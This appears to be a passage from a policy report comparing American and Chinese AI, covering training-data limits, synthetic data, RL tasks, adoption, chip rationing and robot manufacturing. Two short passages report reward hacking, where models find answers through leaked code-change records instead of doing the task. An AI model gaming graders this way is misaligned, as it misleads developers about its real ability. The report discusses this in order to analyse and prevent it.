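If a fivefold saving also held for the largest models, developers could increase training compute another 27-fold before running out of web text. At the current rate, that increase would take a little over two years. Kim and colleagues expect the saving to persist with more data, but a 10²⁷ FLOP run needs 290,000 times as much text as they used. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that repeated, paraphrased and distilled tokens all become less effective as scale increases, so the saving may not hold for the largest models.

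### Text that models write

Models can easily write enough text for training. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. But a model that trains on its own unfiltered output learns nothing new about the world, and after several rounds its writing becomes more uniform and less like human text. Mixing in human text reduces the problem.

Generated data works best when a program can check whether the output is good. The developer can then generate a lot of data and keep only what passes. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered board games by playing against itself. This worked because a program can determine the winner from the rules.

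Generating synthetic data also uses compute. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on it. Suppose a model with one trillion parameters generates 100 trillion tokens. That takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and training a model of the same size on them takes 6 × 10²⁶. If a check rejects nine tokens in ten, the model has to generate ten times as many to end up with 100 trillion, which takes 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than three times the training compute. Generation would take even more chip time than these figures suggest, because memory speed limits how fast chips can generate text.

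### Tasks with answers that software can check

Reinforcement learning relies on the same kind of checking. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter. They report that developers buy tasks, each with an instruction and a grader that scores the result, and environments for the model to work in, such as a collection of code or a copy of Excel. For example, the model might have to fix a bug, after which the grader runs the program's tests.

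The training data are the model's own attempts at these tasks. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens. One round of attempts then costs $480, and using the task five times costs $2,400. A developer's own cost is probably well below $15 per million tokens. Mechanize also sells such tasks and wants developers to pay more for good ones. On the same assumptions, half a million tasks used five times each would produce 80 trillion tokens of attempts, more than the text for a 10²⁷ FLOP run. But each attempt earns only a score, so a token from an attempt probably teaches the model much less than a token of human writing.

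Both substitutes turn compute into data. For a developer that can use them, a shortage of text therefore becomes a greater need for chips.

Tasks can run short as well. If a model always fails or always succeeds at a task, training can't compare successes with failures. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3% at the start, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches about 70%. As models improve, developers have to keep finding harder tasks. They also have to prevent cheating, such as when a model looks up the correct fix in a later version of the code. Barber and Denain call creating good tasks "a key bottleneck", and their interviewees found it harder to control quality than to find experts.

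Some work also cannot be graded reliably. SemiAnalysis observed in 2025 that reasoning models improved most in mathematics and coding, where a program can verify the answer, and struggled where success was harder to define. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that, if this continues, AI might surpass people at improving algorithms, which software can test, but remain short of data for much of the work that matters to the wider economy.

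### What more computing cannot supply

Software cannot easily check whether a legal strategy is sound or a diagnosis sensible, so developers pay people who can. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes one set of tests for which the data company Mercor hired 256 professionals with an average of nearly 13 years' experience. Each spent five to ten days building simulated firms. At $200 an hour, near the top of what Mercor pays, their labour would have cost $2 million to $4 million.

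Records of how companies do their work are also hard to get. Much of this knowledge is in private files and employees' habits, and firms have little reason to give it to a developer that might automate their business. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*, a 2025 TechCrunch article, describes how developers get around this by hiring former workers from those industries. Wider use of AI could also help. Cunningham and colleagues include a feedback loop in which AI-driven growth generates more data, although developers would still need customers' permission to train on much of it.

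Physical work presents another difficulty because physical processes take time. A simulation can predict how a material will behave, but someone has to make and test the material to check the prediction. Villalobos and colleagues expect that AI will eventually have to learn from real observations and experiments to go beyond what people know about the world. Robots could collect some of this data.

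Spending on human data is large but well below spending on compute. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, estimates that each leading American developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on human data. *Feeding the machine*, an article in The Verge, gives rough insider estimates of more than $10 billion for the whole industry in 2025, mostly from about five companies, or closer to $2 billion each. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026.

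Individual items are cheap by comparison. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, a simple copy of a website about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack around $300,000. Suppliers are also growing quickly. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake's annualised revenue from AI training has risen from $550 million to nearly $1 billion. The Information doubts that such start-ups have a lasting advantage over new competitors, which suggests that supply can expand much faster than chip supply can.

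### The American advantage in expert data

The United States has a clear lead in data made by experts. According to one industry count that Dagher cites, four American companies have more than 75% of the market. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* describes Nathan Lambert's visits to most of the leading Chinese developers in spring 2026. Researchers there said data from outside suppliers was relatively poor and it was often better to make their own. ByteDance and Alibaba have labelling teams, while researchers at other companies spend much of their time building environments themselves.

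The quality of Chinese environments may also be a problem. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, report that two-thirds of the environments Xiaomi published had leaks in the records of code changes, which can let a model find the answer without doing the task. They plan to audit environments for Chinese developers, so they have an interest in finding faults. Western developers also struggle with this kind of cheating.

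Chinese developers also buy data from American companies. Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with them, or $83 million each on average. That average is about a twelfth of Hovde's figure for a leading American developer, but it leaves out the data the Chinese companies make themselves. The $500 million estimate is also uncertain because, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, it comes from two data-labelling entrepreneurs who relied on estimates from Tencent and ByteDance executives. Wu, Muldoon and Xia found in *Global data empires* (2025) that the two countries relied on largely separate data industries, so these purchases may be fairly new.

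Dagher wants the American government to ban such sales. A ban would probably slow Chinese developers without stopping them, since they already make much of their own data and can train on the outputs of American models. But making more data would use some of the chips they are short of.

China also has less text in its own language. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content and that the government plans to build national datasets by 2028. If tokens follow the same proportions, the indexed web holds less than 7 trillion Chinese tokens, about a ninth of what a 10²⁷ FLOP training run needs. Chinese developers can reduce the effect of this shortage by training on English text too, since a mathematical proof, for example, is valid in any language. The shortage could matter more in Chinese law, medicine and administration.

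The Chinese government is also trying to increase the amount and quality of data for particular industries, through a draft policy listed in ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). China's factories could supply a great deal of this data, but a Z.ai co-founder complained in People's Daily that the country's good data is "fragmented and scattered". Any Chinese advantage in records of physical work is still only potential.

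### Signs that data had become the limit

The most direct way to test whether compute or data is the tighter limit is to double each in turn while keeping the other the same, and see which improves the model more. Developers can run this test on smaller models, but they have little reason to publish the results.

Outsiders can judge whether data is a tighter limit than compute by watching the price of good tasks. If it were, developers would bid against each other for these tasks, and prices would keep rising even as new suppliers entered the market. Exclusive rights to an environment already cost four to five times as much as shared ones, but developers may pay the extra only to keep the environment from competitors. Total spending is a weaker sign, because a developer that can't find enough good tasks may spend little on them.

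Running out of useful training data would probably not leave a developer with unused chips. As long as customers want more AI than developers can serve, the developer could move its chips from training to inference. Data could then limit the quality of the best model while compute still limited how much work AI did. In China, chips still seem to limit training more than data does. All the developers Lambert visited would have bought more Nvidia chips if they could.

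The clearest sign of a data limit would be a growing gap in how well models do different kinds of work. If developers kept multiplying their training compute, and models kept improving at mathematics and programming but stopped improving at running a project or treating a patient, the missing input would probably be data. Tests would have to measure the second kind of work directly, because the skills that are easiest to test are often also the easiest to train.

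## Adoption: when using AI widely matters more than building the best model

Chips, power and data determine how good a country's AI models can be and how much work they can do. The country's gains from them also depend on how many of its firms, hospitals and ministries use them, and for what. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the spread of AI use, or diffusion, does more for national power over the long run than building the best model.

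### Ding's theory and its historical cases

Ding's 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, is about general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers. These keep improving, have uses in most industries, and become more valuable as people invent things that work with them. Using such a technology widely can matter more than leading in one industry. Doubling productivity in an industry that makes up 3% of a country's economy raises total output by about 3%, while raising productivity by only 10% across 60% of the economy raises it by 6%. A country that sustains such gains for decades also has more money to spend on military and diplomatic influence.

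*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, discusses the historical cases. In the First Industrial Revolution, Britain's large class of mechanics and engineers spread machinery through many trades. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread faster and further in the United States, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

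Ding argues that the winning countries won because they trained large numbers of ordinary engineers to apply the technology. In nineteenth-century Britain, many of these engineers learned at evening lectures, and in the computer age they took degrees in computer science. In a podcast interview, *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* (Kuo, 2025), Ding says that leadership depends less on having a brilliant Silicon Valley than on good channels from it to places like Iowa City.

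The gains from adopting AI can take a long time to arrive. In the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding points out that electrification did not raise American productivity until four decades after the first dynamo, because it depended on other inventions such as the steam turbine. Ding's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (RAND, 2025) therefore compares the AI competition to a marathon. Many people in Washington instead see a sprint to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, and expect the winner to gain a permanent lead.

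### Is China bad at spreading technology?

Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told the US Senate that China had a "diffusion deficit". Ding sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into measures of innovation, such as the quality of a country's top three universities, and measures of diffusion, such as links between businesses and universities. China's average world ranking on innovation was 13.8, close to America's 11.9, but on diffusion it was 47.2, compared with America's 26.9. In 2018, American firms were more than twice as likely as Chinese firms to use cloud computing, through which many firms get access to AI. Only 29 Chinese universities employed someone who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 American universities.

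These figures date from before ChatGPT, and one of Ding's judgements is now out of date. Ding and two co-authors wrote in 2023 that Chinese language models were years behind. By April 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan 2026) put the gap at several months or more. The narrower gap doesn't refute the claim about diffusion, because China could catch up in models and still use them poorly, but it is a reason to want newer evidence.

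Analysts disagree about how well China can put AI to use. Ding, in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, attributes the gap to regulation, a shortage of skilled workers and the slow spread of earlier digital technology. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution*, point to weak demand and falling prices. A factory that cannot sell what it already makes has little reason to pay for software that would help it make more. By contrast, Stimson's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China may already be years ahead in deploying AI, having put it into ports, power grids and hospitals.

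### Objections to the theory

David Kang, one of the reviewers, thinks Japan failed to catch up with the United States partly because it had far fewer people, and even more because political and social complacency delayed economic reforms. China has four times America's population, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, because a large, poor population uses up much of what it produces. By Ding's figures, Japan's economy reached 71% of America's in the early 1990s, and its output per person reached 85% of America's. China's economy is now about 65% of America's, and it is further behind in efficiency than Japan was.

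Daniel Drezner objects that the theory explains the past better than it guides policy, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. Ding answers that researchers can get some idea by counting how many fields mention a technology in their patents. AI seems likely to be general-purpose in any case. A more serious problem is that today's leaders have little reason to prepare for a technology that takes decades to produce benefits, and Ding largely leaves it to them to solve.

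Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers so quickly. The question matters for Ding's theory, which treats a shortage of skilled people as the main obstacle to adoption. Unlike an electric motor, an AI agent can help a company adopt it, by writing the software that connects it to the company's records and explaining the result to the staff. If AI systems can do most of their own installation, the delay in adoption could shrink from decades to years. But they would need chips to do this, so compute would matter more.

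### What slows adoption down

AI can provide some of the skills a firm lacks, but someone still has to know the business well enough to choose the tasks and recognise a bad result. The firm then has to reorganise its work. Factories that replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor gained little until they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the flow of work. Similarly, a bank that uses AI to write loan reports faster will not make more loans if each report still waits a week for a committee.

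Trust and liability slow adoption because someone has to answer for mistakes. Suppose a report takes an employee 60 minutes, and AI can draft it in one minute. If the employee needs 40 minutes to check the draft, AI saves only 19 minutes. If the model becomes reliable enough to need only five minutes of checking, it saves 54. A better model can therefore speed up adoption, which makes the contrast between innovation and diffusion less sharp than Ding's argument suggests. But where the law requires a doctor or engineer to check everything, a better model may save little time until the law changes.

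Procurement adds more delay, especially in government. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin says that the American military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for classified work, and cites reports that planners of the 2026 operations against Iran used a 20-month-old model. Graylin expects Chinese agencies to face shorter delays because China's government reviews models before their public release. But that review covers different risks from military certification, so China's advantage may be smaller than Graylin expects.

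Workers who expect to lose their jobs may also resist AI adoption. The Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen* suggests that this resistance is weaker in China's leading AI cities. Their factories and warehouses rely on migrants who are not registered as local residents, and local officials have little formal responsibility for these workers. This may speed up adoption for a while, but Chen warns that ignoring displaced workers could cause instability later.

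### How widely people use AI in late 2026

Figures for the United States vary widely because they count different things. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports Census Bureau data showing that a quarter of American businesses, most of which are small, use AI, as do more than 60% of those in computing and publishing. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. McKinsey asks companies about results, and in *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% reported an effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

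Many Americans have tried AI at work, but far fewer depend on it, and most companies cannot yet see an effect on their profits. This resembles the early stage of diffusion that Ding describes. Demand for compute could therefore still grow a great deal. If the people who now occasionally use AI at work all began using it daily, the number of daily users would more than triple.

Surveys that cover both countries are older, and CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* shows that they conflict.

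| Survey | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents using AI for work | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

The Microsoft figures are the most relevant to a whole economy, because the business surveys leave out most workers. They show a larger share of people using AI in the United States, although China would still have about 150 million users to America's 58 million. In the SAS survey, more Chinese organisations used generative AI, but a slightly larger share of American organisations had fully implemented it. None of this supports a clear Chinese lead in adoption by the end of 2025, and China's progress in 2026 is harder to judge. Graylin reports that more than 100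 million people a day use Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, but we can infer little from that about use at work.

### AI Plus and China's other races

The Chinese government has made adoption a national goal. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its AI Plus opinion in August 2025. It calls for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, with AI in use throughout the economy and society by 2035. According to the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia, eight ministries followed in December 2025 with a manufacturing plan that sets targets for individual production processes in industries such as steel, textiles and shipbuilding.

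Local governments turn these goals into projects, state funds invest in companies that build applications, and large manufacturers try out the products. This approach helped China expand quickly in solar panels and electric cars, but it also led to overcapacity and price wars. Another weakness of the AI Plus targets is that the opinion does not define penetration precisely, so an official who has to reach 70% may count every firm that has opened a chatbot account. Victor Seow, another of Ding's reviewers, asks by whose measure a technology has been successfully adopted, and warns that people tend to overstate how well technical systems work in practice.

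Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that China's policymakers care more about using AI across the economy than about AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this to shortages in the industry as well as government policy. Chan describes separate races in model efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products, including robots. A country with fewer chips can still compete in each. Chan concludes that the country that best turns AI into broad economic and social gains will eventually win, but says the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and AGI mattered.

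Efficiency and adoption are closely connected. Many Chinese models use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of the model's parameters for each token. A model that has one trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token needs about a twentieth of the arithmetic it would need if it used them all. Chinese developers also store parameters with fewer bits, which saves memory. American developers use both methods, but Chan says the chip shortage has made efficiency more central to Chinese research.

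### Chinese models on American chips

Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose published parameters let anyone with suitable hardware run and modify them. Most of the best American models are available only through their owners' services. According to Chan, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Graylin puts downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models at more than 700 million and reports over 180,000 modified versions. Airbnb uses Qwen for much of its automated customer service.

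Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one developer may download a model many times and another may download it but never run it. Records of requests are better. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, four of the six most-used models in April 2026 were Chinese. But OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and often look for low prices, so they are not typical of large companies.

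In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese and American researchers worked with Chinese open models at similar rates. Researchers at American companies also mentioned these models in papers, but American patents hardly mentioned them, although they often named American models. Jin and colleagues suggest that lawyers and compliance departments discourage companies from disclosing that they use Chinese models. Companies may also avoid the models in commercial products, and patents alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, trust and legal risk seem to matter more as a model gets closer to the market.

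China does not need to supply the chips for this foreign use. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) reports that at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. Many of these companies run Chinese models on American chips. The November 2026 American rule on remote access restricts Chinese companies' use of chips abroad, but it does not stop foreign companies from running Chinese models for their own customers.

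Chinese developers can therefore gain influence abroad, and some revenue, without using up scarce chips at home. Moonshot, for example, requires companies with more than $20 million in annual sales to negotiate terms if they serve its Kimi K3 model. But most of the productivity gains go to the countries where people use the models, so an American firm that saves money with Qwen adds to American output. Open models strengthen China's position as an AI supplier more than they strengthen its economy.

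### Does a country short of chips have to ration AI?

The main objection to treating adoption as a substitute for compute is that using AI also takes compute. A country with too few chips has to choose who gets to use AI and for what, however keen its firms are to adopt it.

How serious this is depends on the kind of use. Suppose 200 million workers each use a chatbot that generates 5,000 tokens a day. Spread evenly over the day, that is about 12 million tokens a second. Epoch AI estimated that the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second with short inputs, so these workers would need less than 0.1% of that capacity. If each worker instead had an agent that generated a million tokens a day, they would need 2.3 billion tokens a second, or about 12% of capacity. With the long inputs that agents often need, the chips could generate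 only 500 million tokens a second, and the workers would need more than four times as many chips as there were. Demand would be even higher during office hours.

A country short of chips could therefore give everyone a chatbot without much difficulty, but it could not give everyone a heavily used agent that runs on a large model. A national adoption rate doesn't show this difference, because it counts workers who use chatbots and workers who use agents alike. China also has more workers than the United States, so it would need more compute to give each of them the same service.

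Supporters of the Chinese approach reply that small, cheap models are good enough for much of the work. Graylin says that recent Chinese models score within a few per cent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price, and that some small Qwen models run on a phone and perform about as well as the best models of a year earlier. A model on a phone uses no data centre capacity. Jin and colleagues cite a Stanford estimate that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

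This reply is convincing for translation, sorting documents and answering routine questions, but weaker for long tasks, where small errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. Two models that score almost the same on a test of short questions can therefore differ greatly in the work a firm can give them. A country short of chips can spread simple uses of AI widely, but it will probably have to ration long tasks that need its best models.

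### A test for whether adoption is the limit

If capable models are available, usage and chip rental prices together help show whether adoption or compute is the limit. Falling rental prices are evidence only if they fall faster than chips improve.

| Rental price of chips | Use of AI | Most likely limit |
|---|---|---|
| Falling faster than chips improve | Stalled | Adoption |
| Falling faster than chips improve | Growing quickly | Neither is severe, as supply is catching up |
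| Rising | Growing quickly | Compute |
| Rising | Stalled | Compute, if users face caps or higher prices |

In the spring of 2026, rents were rising even for old chips, users' demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, and Anthropic was tightening its usage limits. By this test, compute was the main limit on AI use as a whole. The rising rents are not conclusive, because developers also rent chips for training and experiments, and that demand could raise rents even if customers' use stopped growing. The usage limits are stronger evidence, since they show that paying customers wanted more than they could get.

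Compute was scarce even though three-quarters of American businesses did not use AI at all. A small group of heavy users can set the price for everyone. Programmers who keep several agents running all day use far more compute than employees who ask a chatbot a question once a month. Surveys of how many people use AI mostly miss growth in compute use per person, because a programmer who uses 100 times as many tokens as last year still counts as one user.

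The same test works better for one industry at a time. If the price of AI halved, a software company that has reached its usage limit would buy more at once, but a hospital still deciding who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis would buy little more. In 2026 compute was probably the limit in software and other industries where people can check AI's work easily, while adoption was the limit in much of medicine, government and small business. China probably has the same division, along with tighter rationing of its best models and weak demand that gives some firms another reason to hold back.

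For adoption to become the main limit overall, chip supply would have to catch up with demand, which is unlikely before 2028, and programmers' use of agents would have to level off before other professions began to use them as heavily. The price of renting chips would then fall faster than chips improve, while the share of employees who use AI every day stayed low. Better models could delay this by making AI's work easier to trust, and each profession that began to rely on agents would add to the demand for chips.

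## Factories, robots and materials: when AI must act on the physical world

AI can design a machine, but people or robots still have to build it. As AI speeds up the thinking in a project, the physical work takes up a larger share of the total time.

Suppose a new machine takes 100 weeks to develop, with 70 weeks of design and planning and 30 weeks of building and testing prototypes. If AI does the thinking ten times as fast, the 70 weeks become 7. The project then takes 37 weeks, so it goes 2.7 times faster. Engineers call this relation Amdahl's law:

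speedup = 1 ÷ (physical share + thinking share ÷ speedup of the thinking)

Even if the thinking took no time, 30 weeks of physical work would remain, so the project could never go more than 3.3 times faster. Once the project is down to 37 weeks, physical work takes up 81% of the time. Making the AI another ten times faster would then save only about six weeks, while halving the physical work would save 15.

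The ceiling of 3.3 holds only if AI doesn't shorten the physical work. If better designs cut the prototyping from 30 weeks to 20, the project takes 27 weeks and goes 3.7 times faster. But a company with one test rig can't test ten times as many designs, even if AI produces them.

### China's share of world industry

The usual measure of a country's manufacturing is value added, the value of what its factories produce minus the materials and parts they buy. China accounts for about 28% of the world total and the United States for 17%, according to World Bank data reported in *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing* (Aris, 2026). *China's industrial progress opens doors for the world* (Lyu and Chen, 2026), a commentary from China's state news agency, puts China's share at nearly 30%. China's share of more advanced production is slightly lower. *The Hamilton Index, 2026*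 (Ostertag, 2026) finds that China makes nearly a quarter of the output of ten advanced industries, up from 19% in 2012, and leads in seven of them.

China's lead in robots is larger. It installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, up from 54% in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' September 2026 release, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

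| Measure | China | United States | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world manufacturing value added | 28% | 17% | Eurozone 15%, Japan 5% |
| Industrial robots installed in 2025 | 354,000 | 38,500 | Japan 36,000, South Korea 30,000 |
| Share of robots installed in 2025 | 59% | 6% | Japan 6%, South Korea 5% |
| Share of heavy rare earth processing, 2023 | 99% | At most 1%, with all other countries | |

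China installs so many robots partly because it has so many factories. According to the International Federation of Robotics, it has 166 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, fewer than the United States and far fewer than South Korea, which has 1,220. The federation therefore sees room for the Chinese market to grow by 5% to 10% a year through 2029. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that installations in the metal and machinery industry, which makes equipment for other factories, rose 44% in 2025.

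Chinese companies supplied 55% of the robots installed in China that year. Foreign companies supplied the other 159,000, about four times total American purchases, so they also stand to lose many sales if China switches to domestic suppliers.

Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets, including those in many electric motors. The 2023 figure for China's share of processing comes from *The Weakest Link*, an undated paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Other countries may have opened processing plants since then.

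### What data centres need and what robots need

China produces 13 times as much steel as the United States and 20 times as much cement, according to Doshi's *Balancing a Bigger China*, an essay from the Council on Foreign Relations. This advantage matters less for building data centres than the figures suggest, because American data centres are delayed by waits for chips, transformers and turbines, not by a shortage of steel or cement. China's main leverage over them is its supply of rare earth magnets, which are used in cooling systems and other electrical equipment.

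Using AI in production takes machine tools, robots, motors, batteries and sensors. It also takes large numbers of older, simpler chips to manage power and read the sensors. The research firm Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* finds that China's control of raw materials, magnets and batteries gives it the means to delay American production of robots and self-driving vehicles. It also predicts that China will become the main place to assemble these products, which would draw even more parts suppliers there.

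China has already used its exports to pressure other countries. In July 2026, after new European sanctions on Chinese firms, it restricted sales of goods with both civilian and military uses to 14 European organisations, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall. Aris expects this mainly to raise the companies' costs and risks, without directly threatening their core products. A long embargo on magnets could do more damage, because nearly every robot joint needs a motor.

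### The long-run case for China

Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency, describes China as an "engineering state" that can concentrate resources on huge construction projects. Wang used to think this made China better placed to win in the long run. If China could overcome its shortage of compute, it would have almost every other advantage, including more electricity, more researchers and a better coordinated effort to put AI to work. Some Chinese researchers also believe that combining AI models with robots is a better route to general intelligence than working on the models alone, though Wang does not know whether they are right.

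*Voltcraft*, a 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, treats compute production as an industrial contest. Ryan Fedasiuk, who worked on the report, told the newsletter Faster, Please! that China could subsidise AI chips, mass-produce them and undercut foreign competitors, as it did with solar cells, electric cars and steel. He estimates that American companies now make about 20 times as much compute as Chinese ones, and that this could fall to eight times by 2028. He expects China to produce advanced AI chips in volume within five or six years.

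One weakness in the comparison with solar cells is that export controls keep Chinese chipmakers from buying the most advanced machines for printing chips, while solar manufacturers never faced a similar obstacle. Wang thinks Chinese chips will need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. Fedasiuk could still be right about volume, since a country can make many adequate chips before it can make the best.

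Wang has become less confident in China over the past year because the compute gap is widening and the Chinese economy suffers from high unemployment and weak consumption. Weak consumption also matters for robots and other AI products. Rhodium Group argues that China's advantages depend on selling abroad, and that China could be left with factories it cannot use if the United States and its partners closed their markets to Chinese connected devices.

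### Allied factories

The United States does not have to match China's industry on its own. Doshi finds that the United States, together with the European Union, Japan, South Korea, India, Mexico and several other partners, accounts for about half of world manufacturing, compared with a third for China. Browne (2026), in *The US needs ‘allied scale’ to counter China*, gives the same ratio of 1.5 to 1. The World Bank shares are consistent with this, since the United States, the eurozone and Japan alone add up to 37%.

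Getting these countries to act together is difficult. China has more than 200 times America's shipbuilding capacity, and Doshi suggests that Japanese and South Korean shipbuilders, which are two to three times as productive as American ones, could help rebuild the American industry. But President Trump has raised tariffs on allies and threatened to seize territory from one of them, and many partners now want to depend less on the United States. Allied factories also use Chinese magnets and minerals. The combined total is therefore a good measure of what a coalition could do, but it overstates what the United States can count on today.

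### Can AI make up for slower construction?

China also builds factories faster. Epoch AI's report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that, if money were not a constraint, a new robot factory would take six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Western companies can save time by converting existing plants. Ford took eight to ten months to convert a large factory in Louisville to electric vehicles.

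Concrete takes as long to set in Shanghai as in Ohio, so planning, permits and coordination probably cause much of the delay in building Western factories. AI could shorten some of this work, and the United States would have more time to save than China. But factories would still have to wait for public consultations whose length is fixed by law, and for manufacturers to build their machine tools.

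### Installed robots are not general-purpose workers

Most of the five million industrial robots in the world's factories do a narrow set of tasks. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. China's lead in installed robots therefore shows how much repetitive work it has automated, but it is weak evidence of who will make the first robot that can take over most manual jobs.

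Manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Denain and Rivière note that most cannot do much useful work and that customers buy them mainly for research or marketing. Output has been doubling every six months, but that pace is much easier to sustain when production is small.

China's experience with suppliers would matter more if general-purpose robots arrived. The Chinese company Unitree already has about 40% of the world market for four-legged robots. Chinese manufacturers have brought prices for these machines more than 90% below those of the American company Boston Dynamics, to about $1,600 for the simplest models.

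### How fast could robot production grow?

A developer can copy a new model to thousands of computers in a day, but each robot needs its own motors, gears and frame. Denain and Rivière ask how quickly manufacturers could respond if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that people still manage the expansion and do most of the building.

Past emergencies give some idea of how quickly manufacturing can speed up. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. American and European output of artillery shells was flat before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and then grew 1.7-fold a year. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor rose to between 1.4 and 2.2 times its earlier value. Governments forced some of those increases by redirecting whole industries, but demand for a robot that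 could replace a worker might be far larger than demand for shells.

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, sets of gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about three million planetary reducers, one of the main types, each year. Denain and Rivière's humanoid design needs six, so current output could supply at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. A robot with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers. But making reducers requires only micrometre tolerances and no clean rooms, so suppliers can expand much more easily than chipmakers.

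Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Making ten million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant, with 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them, a modest workforce for a major industry. But even if each robot worked around the clock and did the work of four people, a year's output would replace only 40 million workers, while billions of people do physical work.

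### An economy that builds its own workers

Robots could eventually build more robots, along with the factories, mines and power stations they need. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast such an economy could grow, assuming AI can do all human cognitive work. Binder argues that this AI could also control robots, because cognitive jobs such as engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning and physical prediction.

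The calculation uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries. An aluminium smelter needs certain amounts of electricity, ore and machinery for each tonne it makes, and the industries that supply these need inputs of their own. Binder uses these figures to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together if they reinvested their output. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and extra factories would be of little use without workers to staff them, though that second limit would disappear if factories could also make robots to do the work.

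| Assumption | Time for physical output to double |
|---|---|
| Full automation, with 2017 methods | About one year |
| The same, allowing for construction time | Well under two years |
| Half of output goes to consumers | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels | Closer to two years |

These rates apply once automation is complete. Starting from today's economy, which has few suitable robots, Binder expects total output to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, and robot production would reach tens of millions within a few years. This growth is faster than Denain and Rivière expect, mainly because Binder assumes much more capable AI.

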